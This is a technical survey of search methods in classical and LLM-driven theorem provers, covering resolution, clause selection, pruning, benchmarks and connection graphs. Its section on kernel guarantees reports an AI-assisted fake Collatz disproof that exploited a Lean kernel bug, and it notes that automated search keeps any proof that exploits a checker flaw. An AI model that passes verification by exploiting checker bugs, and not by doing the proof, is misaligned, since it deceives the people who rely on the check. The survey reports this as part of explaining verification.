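# Search strategies and graph structures in automated theorem provers and LLM-driven proof search

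## What a proof search looks for, and how provers are tested

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find proofs of mathematical and logical statements. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Logic Theory Machine, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1956. That program used rules of thumb to search for proofs in symbolic logic. Classical provers like this one apply fixed rules of inference. In some newer systems, a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text, proposes steps or whole proofs, and another program checks them.

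Both kinds must find a proof, which is a finite chain of valid steps, among a usually infinite number of chains that a program could build, nearly all of which fail to prove the goal. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, call this combinatorial explosion the critical bottleneck of most early symbolic methods. A prover therefore needs a way to store what it has explored and choose what to try next, and usually a way to discard some of the possibilities.

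### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

In a formal proof, every step follows from axioms, assumptions or earlier steps by a rule from a fixed list, so a machine can check it without understanding the subject. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, in which people or other programs write theorems and proofs as code. Authors usually write tactics rather than every elementary step. A tactic is a command that turns one open goal into zero or more new goals. The proof state at any point consists of the open goals and the assumptions available for each.

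The kernel is the small, trusted part of a proof assistant that checks every finished proof. In Lean, each tactic produces a piece of a proof term, a full record of the proof in the system's basic logic, and the kernel checks that term. As Lean's developers point out, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the whole system. The kernel's check also makes it reasonable to let a language model write proofs, because the model's bad guesses, however many, only waste time.

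### One theorem, two searches

Take the statement "if p and q, then q and p". A proof assistant would normally work on it backwards, from the goal to simpler goals:

| Tactic | Goals still open afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | "if p and q, then q and p" |
| Introduce the assumption, and call it h | "q and p", given h: "p and q" |
| Split the goal | q, given h; p, given h |
| Use the right half of h | p, given h |
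| Use the left half of h | none |

A classical prover would more likely refute the opposite. The statement fails only if p is true, q is true, and "q and p" is false. That gives three clauses, a clause being a statement of the form "A or B or not C":

1. p
2. q
3. not q or not p

John Alan Robinson introduced the resolution rule in 1965. It takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, removes that pair, and joins what remains. Resolving clauses 2 and 3 gives "not p", and resolving that with clause 1 gives the empty clause. The empty clause is a contradiction because it has no part that could be true, so the original statement holds.

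The tactic proof is an example of backward search, which starts from the goal and works back to statements that would suffice to prove it. Forward search starts from known statements and derives consequences. Resolution runs forward, although one of its starting clauses comes from the negated goal, so the goal still has some influence on what the prover derives. Saturation provers keep deriving consequences until they reach a contradiction or can derive nothing new, usually with a routine called the given-clause loop.

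Backward search branches in two ways. A goal is an OR node, because several tactics may apply to it and only one needs to work. A step is an AND node if it succeeds only when all its subgoals do. For example, splitting "q and p" requires proofs of both q and p. Many LLM-driven provers store this structure explicitly as an AND/OR graph.

This difference changes the consequences of a mistake. After introducing h, a prover could legally replace the goal "q and p" with "false", since anything follows from a falsehood. But "false" does not follow from "p and q", so the prover must detect the dead end and go back to try another tactic. A resolution prover has nothing to undo. If it had combined clauses 1 and 3 first, it would have derived "not q", which is also a valid consequence and just as useful here. Its bad choices produce valid but irrelevant clauses that fill the memory and combine with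 one another.

### The size of the space, and ways to cut it

The branching factor is the number of alternatives at each choice, and the depth is the number of successive choices leading to a proof. A tree with branching factor b and depth d has about b^d paths. The tactic proof above has depth three, since its last two tactics are on separate branches. Harder theorems need far more steps. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists a 561-tactic Lean proof of one problem from that year's Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition. If a prover had to find these tactics as a single chain, with only two alternatives at each step, there would be 2^561 possible paths, or about 10^169.

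The same proof consists of 23 theorems with about 24 tactics each. If the 23 statements were given in advance, a blind search with two alternatives per step would face roughly 23 × 2^24 paths, fewer than 400 million. This estimate is crude and leaves out the search for the right 23 statements, but it explains much of the interest in intermediate lemmas.

A heuristic is a hand-written or learned rule, such as "prefer short clauses", that orders what to try next without guaranteeing that the order is right. Pruning discards part of the search space. It is safe if it cannot remove the last remaining proof, and unsafe otherwise. Once the resolution prover has "not p", it can safely delete "not q or not p", because the shorter clause implies the longer one. A limit of two successive tactics would be unsafe, since it rules out the depth-three proof in the table. Keeping only a language model's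 ten most likely suggestions is also unsafe if the proof needs the eleventh. Unsafe pruning can still help, because within an hour of computing time a prover may gain more proofs by searching deeper than it loses by searching less widely.

A search is complete if it finds a proof whenever one exists, given unlimited time and memory. Even without pruning, a bad order of steps can make a search incomplete. For example, a prover can validly try to prove q by proving "q and r" for some r, but splitting that new goal yields q again. A prover that always worked on its newest goal could repeat these steps forever, even if another step would prove q immediately. A fair search avoids this by never postponing a possible step indefinitely. Jiang and colleagues note that resolution with a fair search is complete for refutation, meaning that if the clauses contradict one another, the prover will eventually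 derive the contradiction.

### Why an unsuccessful search need not end

Completeness covers only statements that have a proof. This limit hardly matters in the example, where two symbols are each true or false and a program can settle the question by trying all four combinations. First-order logic, the usual language of classical provers, adds statements about all or some objects in a domain, which may be infinite. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is provable. The core of the argument is that for any computer program, one can write a first-order statement that is provable exactly if the program eventually halts. A general test for provability would therefore also be a general test for halting, which Turing had shown cannot exist.

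A machine can still find a proof of every provable statement by listing all finite proofs in order of length and checking each one. If a statement is unprovable, the search may never end. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable.

For example, take the clauses "0 is good", "x is not good, or x+1 is good", and "0 is not red", which negates the goal "0 is red". Resolution derives that 1 is good, then 2, then 3, and never stops, although a person sees at once that it will never derive anything about red. On some other inputs, the prover runs out of new clauses. If it is complete and has pruned only safely, this shows that no proof exists.

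There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. If a program could compute, from the length of a statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, then checking every proof up to that limit would decide whether the statement is provable, which no program can do in general. Searching for a disproof at the same time does not fully solve the problem, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. In practice, every prover has a resource limit, and a timeout is weak evidence about whether the statement is provable.

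### What a kernel check guarantees

When a search succeeds, the kernel's acceptance of the proof establishes only that one particular formal statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions.

The most common gap is between the formal statement and the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false, although it compiles. This error is fairly harmless because a false statement has no valid proof. An error that makes a theorem too easy is worse, because a search will then succeed without proving the intended theorem.

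Long definitions make such slips hard to spot. A reader would have to check around 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm what Axiom Math's system proved when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups. A file may also prove a different result from the one people associate with it. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

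An accepted formal proof, even of the correct statement, does not show that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch matters a good deal to someone who wants to rely on the written argument, but less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, since any valid proof of the right statement establishes that.

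Axioms are another loophole, but an easier one to close. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and the system treats it as an extra axiom. The editor can show a theorem as proved even when it depends on a lemma that uses "sorry". One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and Lean's developers advise users to check that only the three standard ones appear.

Finally, the kernel is software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N by 3N+1, and Lean's kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), traces the error to a missing check. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped some arguments from an auxiliary definition and so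 didn't check them. An ill-formed argument among them was enough to prove "false". The developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report.

The fake disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), it could even get past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs. Comparator builds the proof in isolation and compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.

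Independent kernels seem to catch some soundness bugs but not all, and opinions differ on how much they help. Paulson, who criticizes Lean's design but grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. But nanoda accepted a bogus proof that exploited a different bug, according to Lean's release notes.

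Lean now ships with four additional kernels, and a user can recheck a project with all of them (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One comes with a machine-checked proof that it is consistent if the set theory used in that proof is consistent. Bugs in compilers and in the surrounding software remain possible. The security firm Trail of Bits got Lean's editor to display a nonsensical proof as checked through a fault in a text-handling function outside the kernel (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

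The Collatz exploit required code that sends specially built definitions straight to the kernel, so an ordinary tactic proof is unlikely to trigger anything like it by accident. But an automated search keeps any proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits a bug in the checker. Lean's developers group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with potentially malicious ones, which seems the right default.

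### Benchmarks and budgets

The standard problem collection for classical provers is TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers). It is also the main source of problems for CASC, a yearly competition that ranks provers by how many problems they solve within a time limit. The organizers choose new problems each year and leave out those too easy for current systems. This keeps CASC difficult as provers improve, unlike a fixed test, but it also means that raw scores from different years are not comparable.

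The two best-known tests for Lean provers are fixed sets of problems. MiniF2F contains 488 statements from school and olympiad mathematics, half of them reserved for testing. PutnamBench consists of problems from the Putnam competition. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced it to Lean users, the methods its creators had tried had together solved only 1 of its 640 Lean problems.

Papers usually report pass@k, the share of problems a prover solves in at least one of k independent attempts. If a prover has probability s of solving a given problem in one attempt, its probability over k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Pass@k is the average of this probability over the benchmark, and it can rise steeply with k. Suppose one prover has a 5% chance on every problem, while another has a 10% chance on half of them and none on the rest. Both score 5% at k = 1, but at k = 32 the first scores about 81% and the second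 about 48%. Comparing two provers at different values of k is therefore close to meaningless.

Results at the same k can still be hard to compare, because an "attempt" has no standard size. It may be one text from a language model, a tree search with thousands of tactic calls, or a team of agents working for days. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports this in unusual detail. Its system made one attempt at each problem per run, but a successful proof took 2,538 calls to Lean on average and 37,061 at most. The average cost was about $74 per problem, ranging from 9 cents to $1,469. Problems left unsolved at $100 got a second run with a limit of $300, then one with a limit of $1,000, and the last few got up to $500 more. A fair comparison of search methods would use the same model and the same budget, whether measured in tokens, Lean calls, hours or dollars.

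By late 2026 both Lean benchmarks are largely saturated. ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved nearly all of miniF2F by mid-2025. On PutnamBench, which had grown to 672 problems, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reports a score of 637 for December 2025, and the same company's system finished solving the full set on 25 August 2026. It also found 28 formal statements that did not match the English originals, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. Older scores therefore come from a slightly different test, in which some problems may have been easier or harder than intended, or impossible.

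A saturated benchmark can still show which method finds proofs with fewer resources, but not which can solve harder problems. To test that, Lean's developers run lean-eval, a public collection of hard formalization problems that takes new submissions and checks solutions with comparator. Most of the problems have known informal solutions, so lean-eval mainly tests whether a system can turn known mathematics into a complete formal proof. Axiom Math's prover leads Lean's public ranking with 264 problems solved.

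## Provers that derive consequences until they reach a contradiction

The strongest classical provers for first-order logic are saturation provers, which convert the axioms and the negated goal into clauses and start from those. Otter, which William McCune developed at Argonne National Laboratory, was the first widely distributed, high-performance prover for first-order logic, and Prover9 is its successor. Two leading provers today are E, by Stephan Schulz, and Vampire, developed jointly by groups in Vienna, Manchester, Southampton and Prague.

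First-order clauses have more structure than the p and q of the earlier example. P(a) means that object a has property P, and f(a) is the object that function f assigns to a. A variable such as x stands for any object, so the clause P(x) means that everything has property P. A clause's literals are the statements, negated or not, that it joins with "or".

### The given-clause loop

According to *New Implementation Framework for Saturation-Based Reasoning* (2008), practically all modern saturation provers rank clauses, pick one, and perform all of its inferences at once. This is coarser than the ideal strategy of ranking all possible inferences and always performing the most promising one.

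The prover keeps two sets of clauses. Active clauses have already taken part in inferences, while passive clauses are still waiting. At the start, every clause is passive. One common version of the loop, which Rawson and Reger set out in *Old or Heavy?* (2019), repeats these steps:

1. Select a passive clause, called the given clause, and make it active.
2. Derive everything that the inference rules allow from the given clause and the active clauses.
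3. Simplify each new clause with the help of the active ones, and delete it if it is redundant. If the empty clause appears, stop and report a proof.
4. Use each remaining new clause to simplify the active clauses, then add it to the passive set. Any active clause that changes goes through step 3 again.

The search also ends if the passive set runs empty.

The Discount loop, named after an older prover, uses only active clauses for simplification. The Otter loop also uses passive clauses, so it finds more redundant clauses but takes more time per clause. Vampire offers both loops.

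Two clauses can combine only after the prover has selected both. This puzzles users often enough that the *OTTER 3.3 Reference Manual* has a paragraph explaining why the program may fail to make an inference when it already has all the clauses it needs: one of them is still passive.

The passive set grows roughly with the square of the active set. In *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving*, Schulz and Möhrmann put the size of E's passive set at about 30 million clauses after 300 seconds. The selection in step 1 is therefore the main decision in the search.

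### What the inference rules allow

When clauses contain variables, a prover must find a substitution that makes two statements match before it can resolve the clauses. This step is called unification. For example, P(a) matches the P(x) in "not P(x) or P(f(x))" if x is a, and resolving the two clauses gives P(f(a)). The prover uses the most general substitution that works, so a single inference can cover infinitely many cases.

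Modern provers handle equality with a rule called superposition. Treating "=" as an ordinary relation would require axioms such as "if x = y and y = z, then x = z", which combine with almost every clause. Superposition takes an equation l = r from one clause, finds a term in another clause that unifies with l, and replaces that term with r. The other literals of both clauses stay in the result. For example, from "f(x) = x or not R(x)" and "Q(f(a))", it derives "Q(a) or not R(a)".

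Superposition can also combine an equation with itself. Given f(f(x)) = g(x), replacing the inner pair of f's in f(f(f(x))) gives f(g(x)), and replacing the outer pair gives g(f(x)). The two results must be equal, so the prover adds f(g(x)) = g(f(x)).

What keeps this under control is a term ordering, which the prover fixes before the search and which determines which of two terms is simpler. Vampire uses the Knuth-Bendix ordering, which mainly compares numbers of symbols. In any such ordering, a term is more complex than its parts, and no term can become simpler forever. The ordering forbids three kinds of inference:

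- The prover may not use an equation to replace a simpler term with a more complex one. It may turn f(f(a)) into g(a), but not g(a) into f(f(a)).
- It may not rewrite inside the simpler side of an equation.
- It may not resolve or rewrite on just any literal of a clause, but only on selected ones.

*Selecting the Selection* (Reger, Suda and colleagues, 2016) gives a condition under which the last restriction preserves completeness. In every clause, the prover must select either a negated literal or all the literals that are maximal in the ordering. When the ordering cannot compare two terms, such as x + y and y + x, the prover has to allow an equation between them to be used in both directions.

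### A three-step proof and an endless chain

Take these three clauses:

1. P(a)
2. not P(x) or P(f(x))
3. not P(f(f(a)))

If a is 0, f adds one and P means "is good", clauses 1 and 2 are those of the earlier example about good numbers, and clause 3 negates the goal "2 is good". Three resolution steps refute the set:

4. not P(f(a)), from clauses 3 and 2 with x = f(a)
5. not P(a), from clauses 4 and 2 with x = a
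6. the empty clause, from clauses 5 and 1

With a poor selection order, the prover may never find this proof. Suppose it selects the literal "not P(x)" in clause 2, so that it reasons forward from P(a). It makes clauses 1 and 2 active and derives P(f(a)). If it then always picks the newest clause, it derives P(f(f(a))), P(f(f(f(a)))) and so on without end. P(f(f(a))) contradicts clause 3, but clause 3 is still passive, so a Discount loop never combines them. The Otter loop could find this contradiction, because it also compares new clauses with passive ones, but it would miss one that took several steps to reach.

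Selecting clauses in a better order solves the problem. A prover that picks the oldest clause first reaches clause 3 on its third selection. One that picks the shortest clause first also reaches it soon, since clause 3 has only four symbols and the clauses in the chain keep getting longer.

The other remedy is to select a different literal. In clause 2, P(f(x)) is the maximal literal because f(x) is more complex than x. If the prover selects it instead of "not P(x)", clauses 1 and 2 cannot combine, so the chain cannot start, and the rules allow only steps 4, 5 and 6. Both selections satisfy the completeness condition, so there is no purely theoretical reason to prefer either, but the search space is infinite if the prover selects "not P(x)" and contains only three clauses if it selects P(f(x)).

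### The derivation graph and the indexes

Every derived clause has parents that already existed when it was derived. So if each clause is a node with arrows from its parents, the search builds a directed acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows returns to its start. The graph is not always a tree, because a clause can have many children and two of its descendants can combine to produce another clause. In the example, clause 2 is a parent of both clause 4 and clause 5.

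When the prover finds the empty clause, it follows the arrows back to the axioms and prints the clauses on the way as the proof. CASC, the yearly prover competition, requires these proofs to be acyclic and to list exactly the parents that each step used (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*).

The graph records the search, but a saturation prover does not use it to choose the next step. A tactic prover chooses a place in its tree and continues from there, whereas a saturation prover has no current position and picks its next clause from one large pool of passive clauses. At most, each clause carries a small summary of its ancestry, such as the number of inferences used to derive it or whether it descends from the goal.

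A finished graph shows how much work was wasted. Schulz and Möhrmann measured the share of selected clauses that ended up in the proof. The share was low on about 2,000 non-trivial problems that all four heuristics they compared could solve, even though these problems were fairly easy.

Provers spend much of their computing time finding clauses that can be combined in an inference. Comparing each given clause with every active clause would be far too slow, so provers look up candidates in term indexes. A discrimination tree, for example, stores terms symbol by symbol, and terms with the same beginning share a branch. A search for clauses to combine with P(f(a)) can then skip all terms that begin with a symbol other than P.

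Provers use different indexes for different operations. Vampire uses code trees for rewriting and for finding duplicate clauses, and substitution trees for other inferences (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, *The Vampire Diary*, 2025). E stores each distinct term only once, so its terms also form a directed acyclic graph, and rewriting a shared term changes it everywhere it occurs. To find clauses that might imply another clause, E compares counts of features such as symbols. A clause with three occurrences of the symbol f cannot be a more general version of one with two, so comparing counts quickly rules out most candidates. These techniques affect how many clauses the prover can process in a given time, but not which proofs exist.

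### Choosing the next clause

The two basic heuristics for choosing the next clause use its age and its weight. Picking the oldest clause first amounts to a breadth-first search and never postpones a clause forever. A clause's weight is usually its number of symbols. Rawson and Reger justify picking light clauses first by noting that the empty clause has no symbols and that light clauses tend to be more general and to have fewer children.

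Most provers alternate between two queues. With an age-weight ratio of 1:5, the prover picks one clause by age for every five by weight. Schulz and Möhrmann tested 14 heuristics in E on 13,774 provable TPTP problems, with 300 seconds for each problem:

| Heuristic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Oldest first | 4,930 (36%) |
| Lightest first | 5,340 (39%) |
| Either of these two, in separate runs | 6,329 (46%) |
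| Ten lightest, then one oldest | 7,385 (54%) |
| The same, but with all input clauses early | 7,467 (54%) |
| Mix of five criteria, tuned by an evolutionary algorithm | 8,423 (61%) |

Alternating between the age and weight queues in one run solved about 1,000 more problems than two separate runs, one per queue, solved between them with twice the total time. Many proofs apparently need some clauses that only the age queue reaches in time and others that only the weight queue reaches in time, and separate runs can't share clauses.

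The exact ratio matters much less. In the same experiment, E solved between 7,220 and 7,385 problems with ratios from 1:2 to 1:15. Rawson and Reger ran Vampire for one second per problem with 29 ratios. After they excluded trivial problems and those that no ratio solved, 7,947 remained. Every ratio between 1:1 and 1:12 solved 90 to 92 percent of these. The choice can still matter a lot for a single problem, since Vampire needed on average almost four times as many selections with the worst successful ratio as with the best. The extreme ratio 1:1024 solved only 73 percent of the problems, but these included 23 that no other ratio solved.

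Selecting clauses by age or weight ignores the goal. A simple correction is to give a lower weight to symbols that occur in the goal, or a higher weight to clauses that do not descend from it. In Schulz and Möhrmann's test, goal-directed weights alone did no better than ordinary ones. Combined with an age queue at a 1:5 ratio, they solved 7,379 problems, while ordinary weights at the same ratio solved 7,331. The 7,379 included 62 that none of the other 13 heuristics solved.

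Bártek and Suda (2023), in *How Much Should This Symbol Weigh?*, found a larger benefit from goal direction in Vampire. They mainly study a neural network that chooses the symbol weights, which is one of several ways to learn clause selection. With the network's weights, Vampire solved 6.6% more problems than with uniform weights and 2.1% more than with goal-directed weights, so goal direction alone must have gained about 4%.

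The set-of-support strategy, which Otter used, is stricter. The user divides the input into supported clauses, typically just the negated goal, and unsupported ones, typically the axioms. Every inference must involve a supported clause or one of its descendants. This rules out the chain in the example, since P(f(a)) follows from axioms alone. *Finding Proofs in Tarskian Geometry* (2016) describes this as the normal setting for proving geometry theorems with Otter, but notes that supporting all clauses, which removes the restriction, sometimes worked.

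The strategy is complete for plain resolution if the axioms do not contradict one another, but it can become incomplete when a prover adds other restrictions. Suppose only clause 3 has support and the prover selects "not P(x)" in clause 2. Clause 3 could combine with clause 2 only through P(f(x)), which the prover has not selected, so the search stops at once without a proof. Neither restriction alone would have prevented the prover from finding one.

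Heuristics also guide literal selection. Reger and colleagues observe that a slowly growing search space is usually better, even if the shortest proof becomes longer, so they prefer literals that can unify with few others, such as long ones with few variables. Their lookahead selection estimates how many new clauses each literal would produce at that point in the search and selects the one with the fewest. In their experiments, lookahead selection helped solve hard problems that other methods could not.

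### Deleting clauses without losing the proof

Good ordering is not enough when the passive set contains millions of clauses. Provers also delete clauses that cannot be necessary. Three methods do most of this work:

- **Tautology deletion** removes clauses that are always true, such as "P(a) or not P(a) or Q(b)". They add no information.
- **Subsumption** removes a clause if a more general one is present. P(x) subsumes "P(a) or Q(b)", because replacing x with a gives a part of the longer clause.
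- **Rewriting**, also called demodulation, replaces a clause with a simpler equivalent. With the equation f(f(x)) = x, the prover turns P(f(f(a))) into P(a) and deletes the original.

Superposition keeps both parent clauses and adds a third. Rewriting is similar, but it replaces the clause it rewrites, so the number of clauses stays the same. The term ordering guarantees that rewriting terminates.

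All three are cases of redundancy. Roughly, a clause is redundant if it follows from smaller clauses that the prover already has, so removing it doesn't reduce what the prover can prove. Bártek and colleagues point out that no program can recognize redundancy in every case, so Vampire only tests for forms that it can detect with little computation.

Safe deletion does not remove the chain P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))) and so on in the example, because these clauses are true for different reasons and none is a more general version of another. The prover has to avoid them through its choice of clauses or literals.

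### Deleting more than is safe

A saturation prover cannot usefully work from a whole library of a hundred thousand theorems to prove a small fact, so premise selection picks a few hundred or a few thousand of them before the search begins. This is unsafe because the search cannot recover a theorem that the selection left out.

SInE, which Kryštof Hoder developed, selects axioms starting from the symbols in the goal. It treats each axiom as being mainly about its rarest symbol, adds the axioms whose rarest symbol occurs in the goal, and then repeats the process with the symbols of the added axioms. For example, if "prime" is rarer than "integer" in the library, SInE treats "every prime is an integer" as an axiom about primes and does not add it for a goal that mentions only integers. This is usually sensible, since most proofs about integers do not need that axiom. But if the goal is "some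 integer exists" and the only way to prove it is from "7 is prime", SInE leaves out an axiom that the proof needs. A tolerance setting allows SInE to also select an axiom through symbols slightly more common than its rarest one, and a depth limit stops the process early.

MePo, named after Jia Meng and Lawrence Paulson, does a similar job for Isabelle. It scores each theorem by the share of its symbols that are already relevant, with rare symbols counting for more. It accepts the theorems that score above a threshold, adds their symbols to the relevant ones, and repeats with a higher threshold.

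Results from CASC suggest that the gains from premise selection can far outweigh the losses on large libraries. For the 2008 large-theory division, TPTP lists two versions of SInE in the top places, which solved 88 and 86 of the 150 problems. Vampire solved 76 and E solved 34. The systems differed in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of premise selection.

Provers can also lose a proof during the search. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) notes that some discard very heavy clauses to save memory. In the example, suppose a prover deletes every derived clause with more than three symbols. A backward search can still find the proof, since "not P(f(a))" has three symbols and "not P(a)" has two. A forward search cannot reach the contradiction, because it deletes P(f(f(a))), which has four.

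Vampire's default method, the limited resource strategy, uses the time limit in a similar way. It estimates from its current speed which passive clauses it will not reach before the deadline, and discards them. If the estimate is right, discarding them does no harm, because the prover would never have used those clauses. If the prover speeds up later, it may miss a proof.

Even the inference rules can keep a prover from finding a contradiction, depending on which literals are selected for inference. Reger and colleagues give an example with four clauses, marking the selected literals with brackets: "p or [q]", "[p] or not q", "[not p] or q" and "not p or [not q]". The set is contradictory, but with these selections resolution can derive only tautologies. Reger and colleagues still call such incomplete selections invaluable for solving many problems, because these selections keep the search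 space even smaller.

The drawback of an incomplete search is that the user learns less when it fails. If the search runs out of clauses, a proof may still exist, so Vampire has to give up without an answer, as *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) notes. This is a small loss for someone who only wants proofs, since most searches for hard theorems end in a timeout anyway.

### Splitting clauses with a SAT solver

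Long clauses are a problem for saturation. Resolving a clause of m literals with one of n literals usually gives one of m + n − 2, so long clauses tend to produce longer ones. AVATAR, introduced in Vampire in 2014, splits long clauses into independent parts and uses a SAT solver to keep track of the splits. A SAT solver searches for true and false values that satisfy a set of clauses without variables, and learns from failed attempts.

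Consider "P(x) or Q(y)" together with "not P(a)" and "not Q(b)". The two literals of the first clause share no variable, so it amounts to "everything is P, or everything is Q". AVATAR proceeds as follows:

1. It labels the parts A and B and passes "A or B" to the SAT solver.
2. The solver proposes an assignment, say A true and B false. Vampire adds P(x) to its clauses, with a note that it depends on A.
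3. P(x) contradicts "not P(a)". Since the contradiction depends on A, Vampire passes "not A" to the solver.
4. The solver now has to make B true. Vampire withdraws P(x) and everything derived from it, and adds Q(y).
5. Q(y) contradicts "not Q(b)", so Vampire passes on "not B". No assignment satisfies "A or B", "not A" and "not B", which completes the refutation.

Vampire must also restore any clause that it deleted only because of a withdrawn assumption. Otherwise the deletion could be unsafe.

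*AVATAR Modulo Theories* (2016) describes this as turning one search into a sequence of searches on much smaller problems. It replaces the SAT solver with one that also handles theories such as arithmetic, so that the solver does not propose arithmetically impossible assignments.

With AVATAR, Vampire proved more than 400 TPTP problems that no prover had solved before, most of them quickly, which is an unusually large gain for a single technique. It also solved nearly all the problems that any of Vampire's 481 earlier splitting variants had solved, so users no longer had to guess which variant to choose.

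### Running many strategies

For most other choices, nobody has found a setting that works everywhere. Bártek and colleagues report that Vampire has more than 200 options and that its behavior is so chaotic that even experts often guess wrong. They advise against running a single strategy (a combination of option settings). Vampire normally runs through a schedule of many strategies until one succeeds.

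Schedules work well because successful searches tend to be short. In Schulz and Möhrmann's experiment, every heuristic found roughly 80% of its proofs within the first second of a 300-second limit. When a strategy has failed for several seconds, switching to a different one is often a better use of the remaining time. A schedule can also try strategies that a single search cannot combine, such as those with different term orderings.

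Developers choose schedules by experiment. For Vampire, a tool called Spider tries random strategies on a set of training problems and selects those that complement one another. In Sutcliffe's proceedings, Schulz describes a greedy method for E. It sorts problems into classes by simple features, such as the number of clauses and whether they contain equations. For each class, the schedule begins with the strategy that solves the most problems and then adds the one that solves the most of those remaining. Schulz thoroughly evaluated about 1,615 strategies, and 420 of them were added to the prover.

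A schedule can fit its training problems too closely. To counter this, CASC favors new problems, bans stored information about individual problems, and randomly reorders the formulas.

### Competition results

In 2025, Vampire became the first system to win all eight divisions of CASC, according to CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025). TPTP gives the scores. The last column shows the best result by any prover other than Vampire, whether or not it competed for the prize:

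| Division (2025) | Problems | Vampire 5.0 | Best other prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | 500 | 455 | 402 (CSI_Enigma) |
| Higher-order theorems | 500 | 449 | 415 (Zipperposition) |
| First-order theorems with arithmetic | 150 | 131 | 108 (cvc5) |
| Typed first-order non-theorems | 150 | 110 | 86 (iProver) |
| Problems reducible to finite propositional ones | 200 | 186 | 168 (iProver) |
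| Single equations | 300 | 263 | 258 (Twee) |
| Goals from Isabelle's Sledgehammer | 1,000 | 434 | 429 (E) |
| "I Challenge yoU" | 101 | 69 | 46 (CSI_Enigma) |

Prover9, which the organizers include every year as a fixed comparison, solved 119 of the 500 first-order theorems, while Vampire solved 455. Part of the gap comes from hardware, since Prover9 used only one processor core, but most of it probably comes from Vampire's better search. Year-to-year progress is harder to see. The previous version, Vampire 4.9, solved 466 of the first-order theorems and slightly outscored Vampire 5.0 in four of the eight divisions, including that one. But in three of those four, TPTP records no proof output for the older version, so the two versions may not have done quite the same work there.

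TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that Vampire again won every division on 27 July 2026. The four divisions this year were higher-order theorems, first-order theorems, first-order non-theorems and single equations. According to Sutcliffe, 23 systems took part, including earlier winners that ran for comparison. The systems ran on eight-core processors, and a TPTP log of one Vampire run shows a 180-second limit.

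Vampire has also done well on problems from current mathematical research. The Equational Theories Project, a large collaboration, set out to determine which simple algebraic laws imply which others. Janota (2025) found in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* that Vampire could prove all the true implications under consideration. These problems suit a saturation prover because each consists of a few short equations and needs no large library.

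In the Sledgehammer division, which is closer to everyday work in a proof assistant, the best provers solved fewer than half of the problems. E finished slightly behind Vampire but solved 36 problems that no other system solved, while Vampire 5.0 solved only four, so a user of a proof assistant has good reason to run both.

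## Provers that search a graph of connections, conflicts or equalities

The name "graph-based prover" covers several designs with little in common. A saturation prover builds a graph too, but only as a record of what it has derived. In four other designs, the graph determines which steps the prover can take next:

- A **connection graph** links pairs of literals that resolution could cancel.
- A **connection tableau** is a tree of clauses, joined by such links, that grows until it is a proof.
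- An **implication graph** shows which of a SAT solver's assumptions forced which conclusions.
- An **e-graph** groups terms that the prover knows to be equal.

People also use the name for systems that store geometric facts or tactic proofs in a graph, which later sections cover. The three clauses from the previous section again serve as an example:

1. P(a)
2. not P(x) or P(f(x))
3. not P(f(f(a)))

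### Connection graphs

Resolution provers of the early 1970s spent much of their time looking for clauses that could resolve with each other. Kowalski, in *A Proof Procedure Using Connection Graphs* (1975), proposed storing this information permanently. Every literal of every clause is a node. A link joins two literals in different clauses if some substitution makes one the negation of the other, so each link stands for one possible resolution step. The prover repeats four operations until the empty clause appears:

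1. Select a link, resolve on it, and add the resulting clause.
2. Delete the link.
3. Connect the new clause. Its literals inherit links from the parent literals they came from, except where the substitutions are incompatible. If a parent can resolve with a copy of itself, the new clause may also get links to that parent.
4. Delete tautologies and every clause with a pure literal, meaning one that has no links. This removes further links and may make other literals pure, so the deletions can spread.

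A prover can delete any clause that contains a pure literal, because a refutation must cancel every literal of each clause it uses, and nothing can cancel a pure literal.

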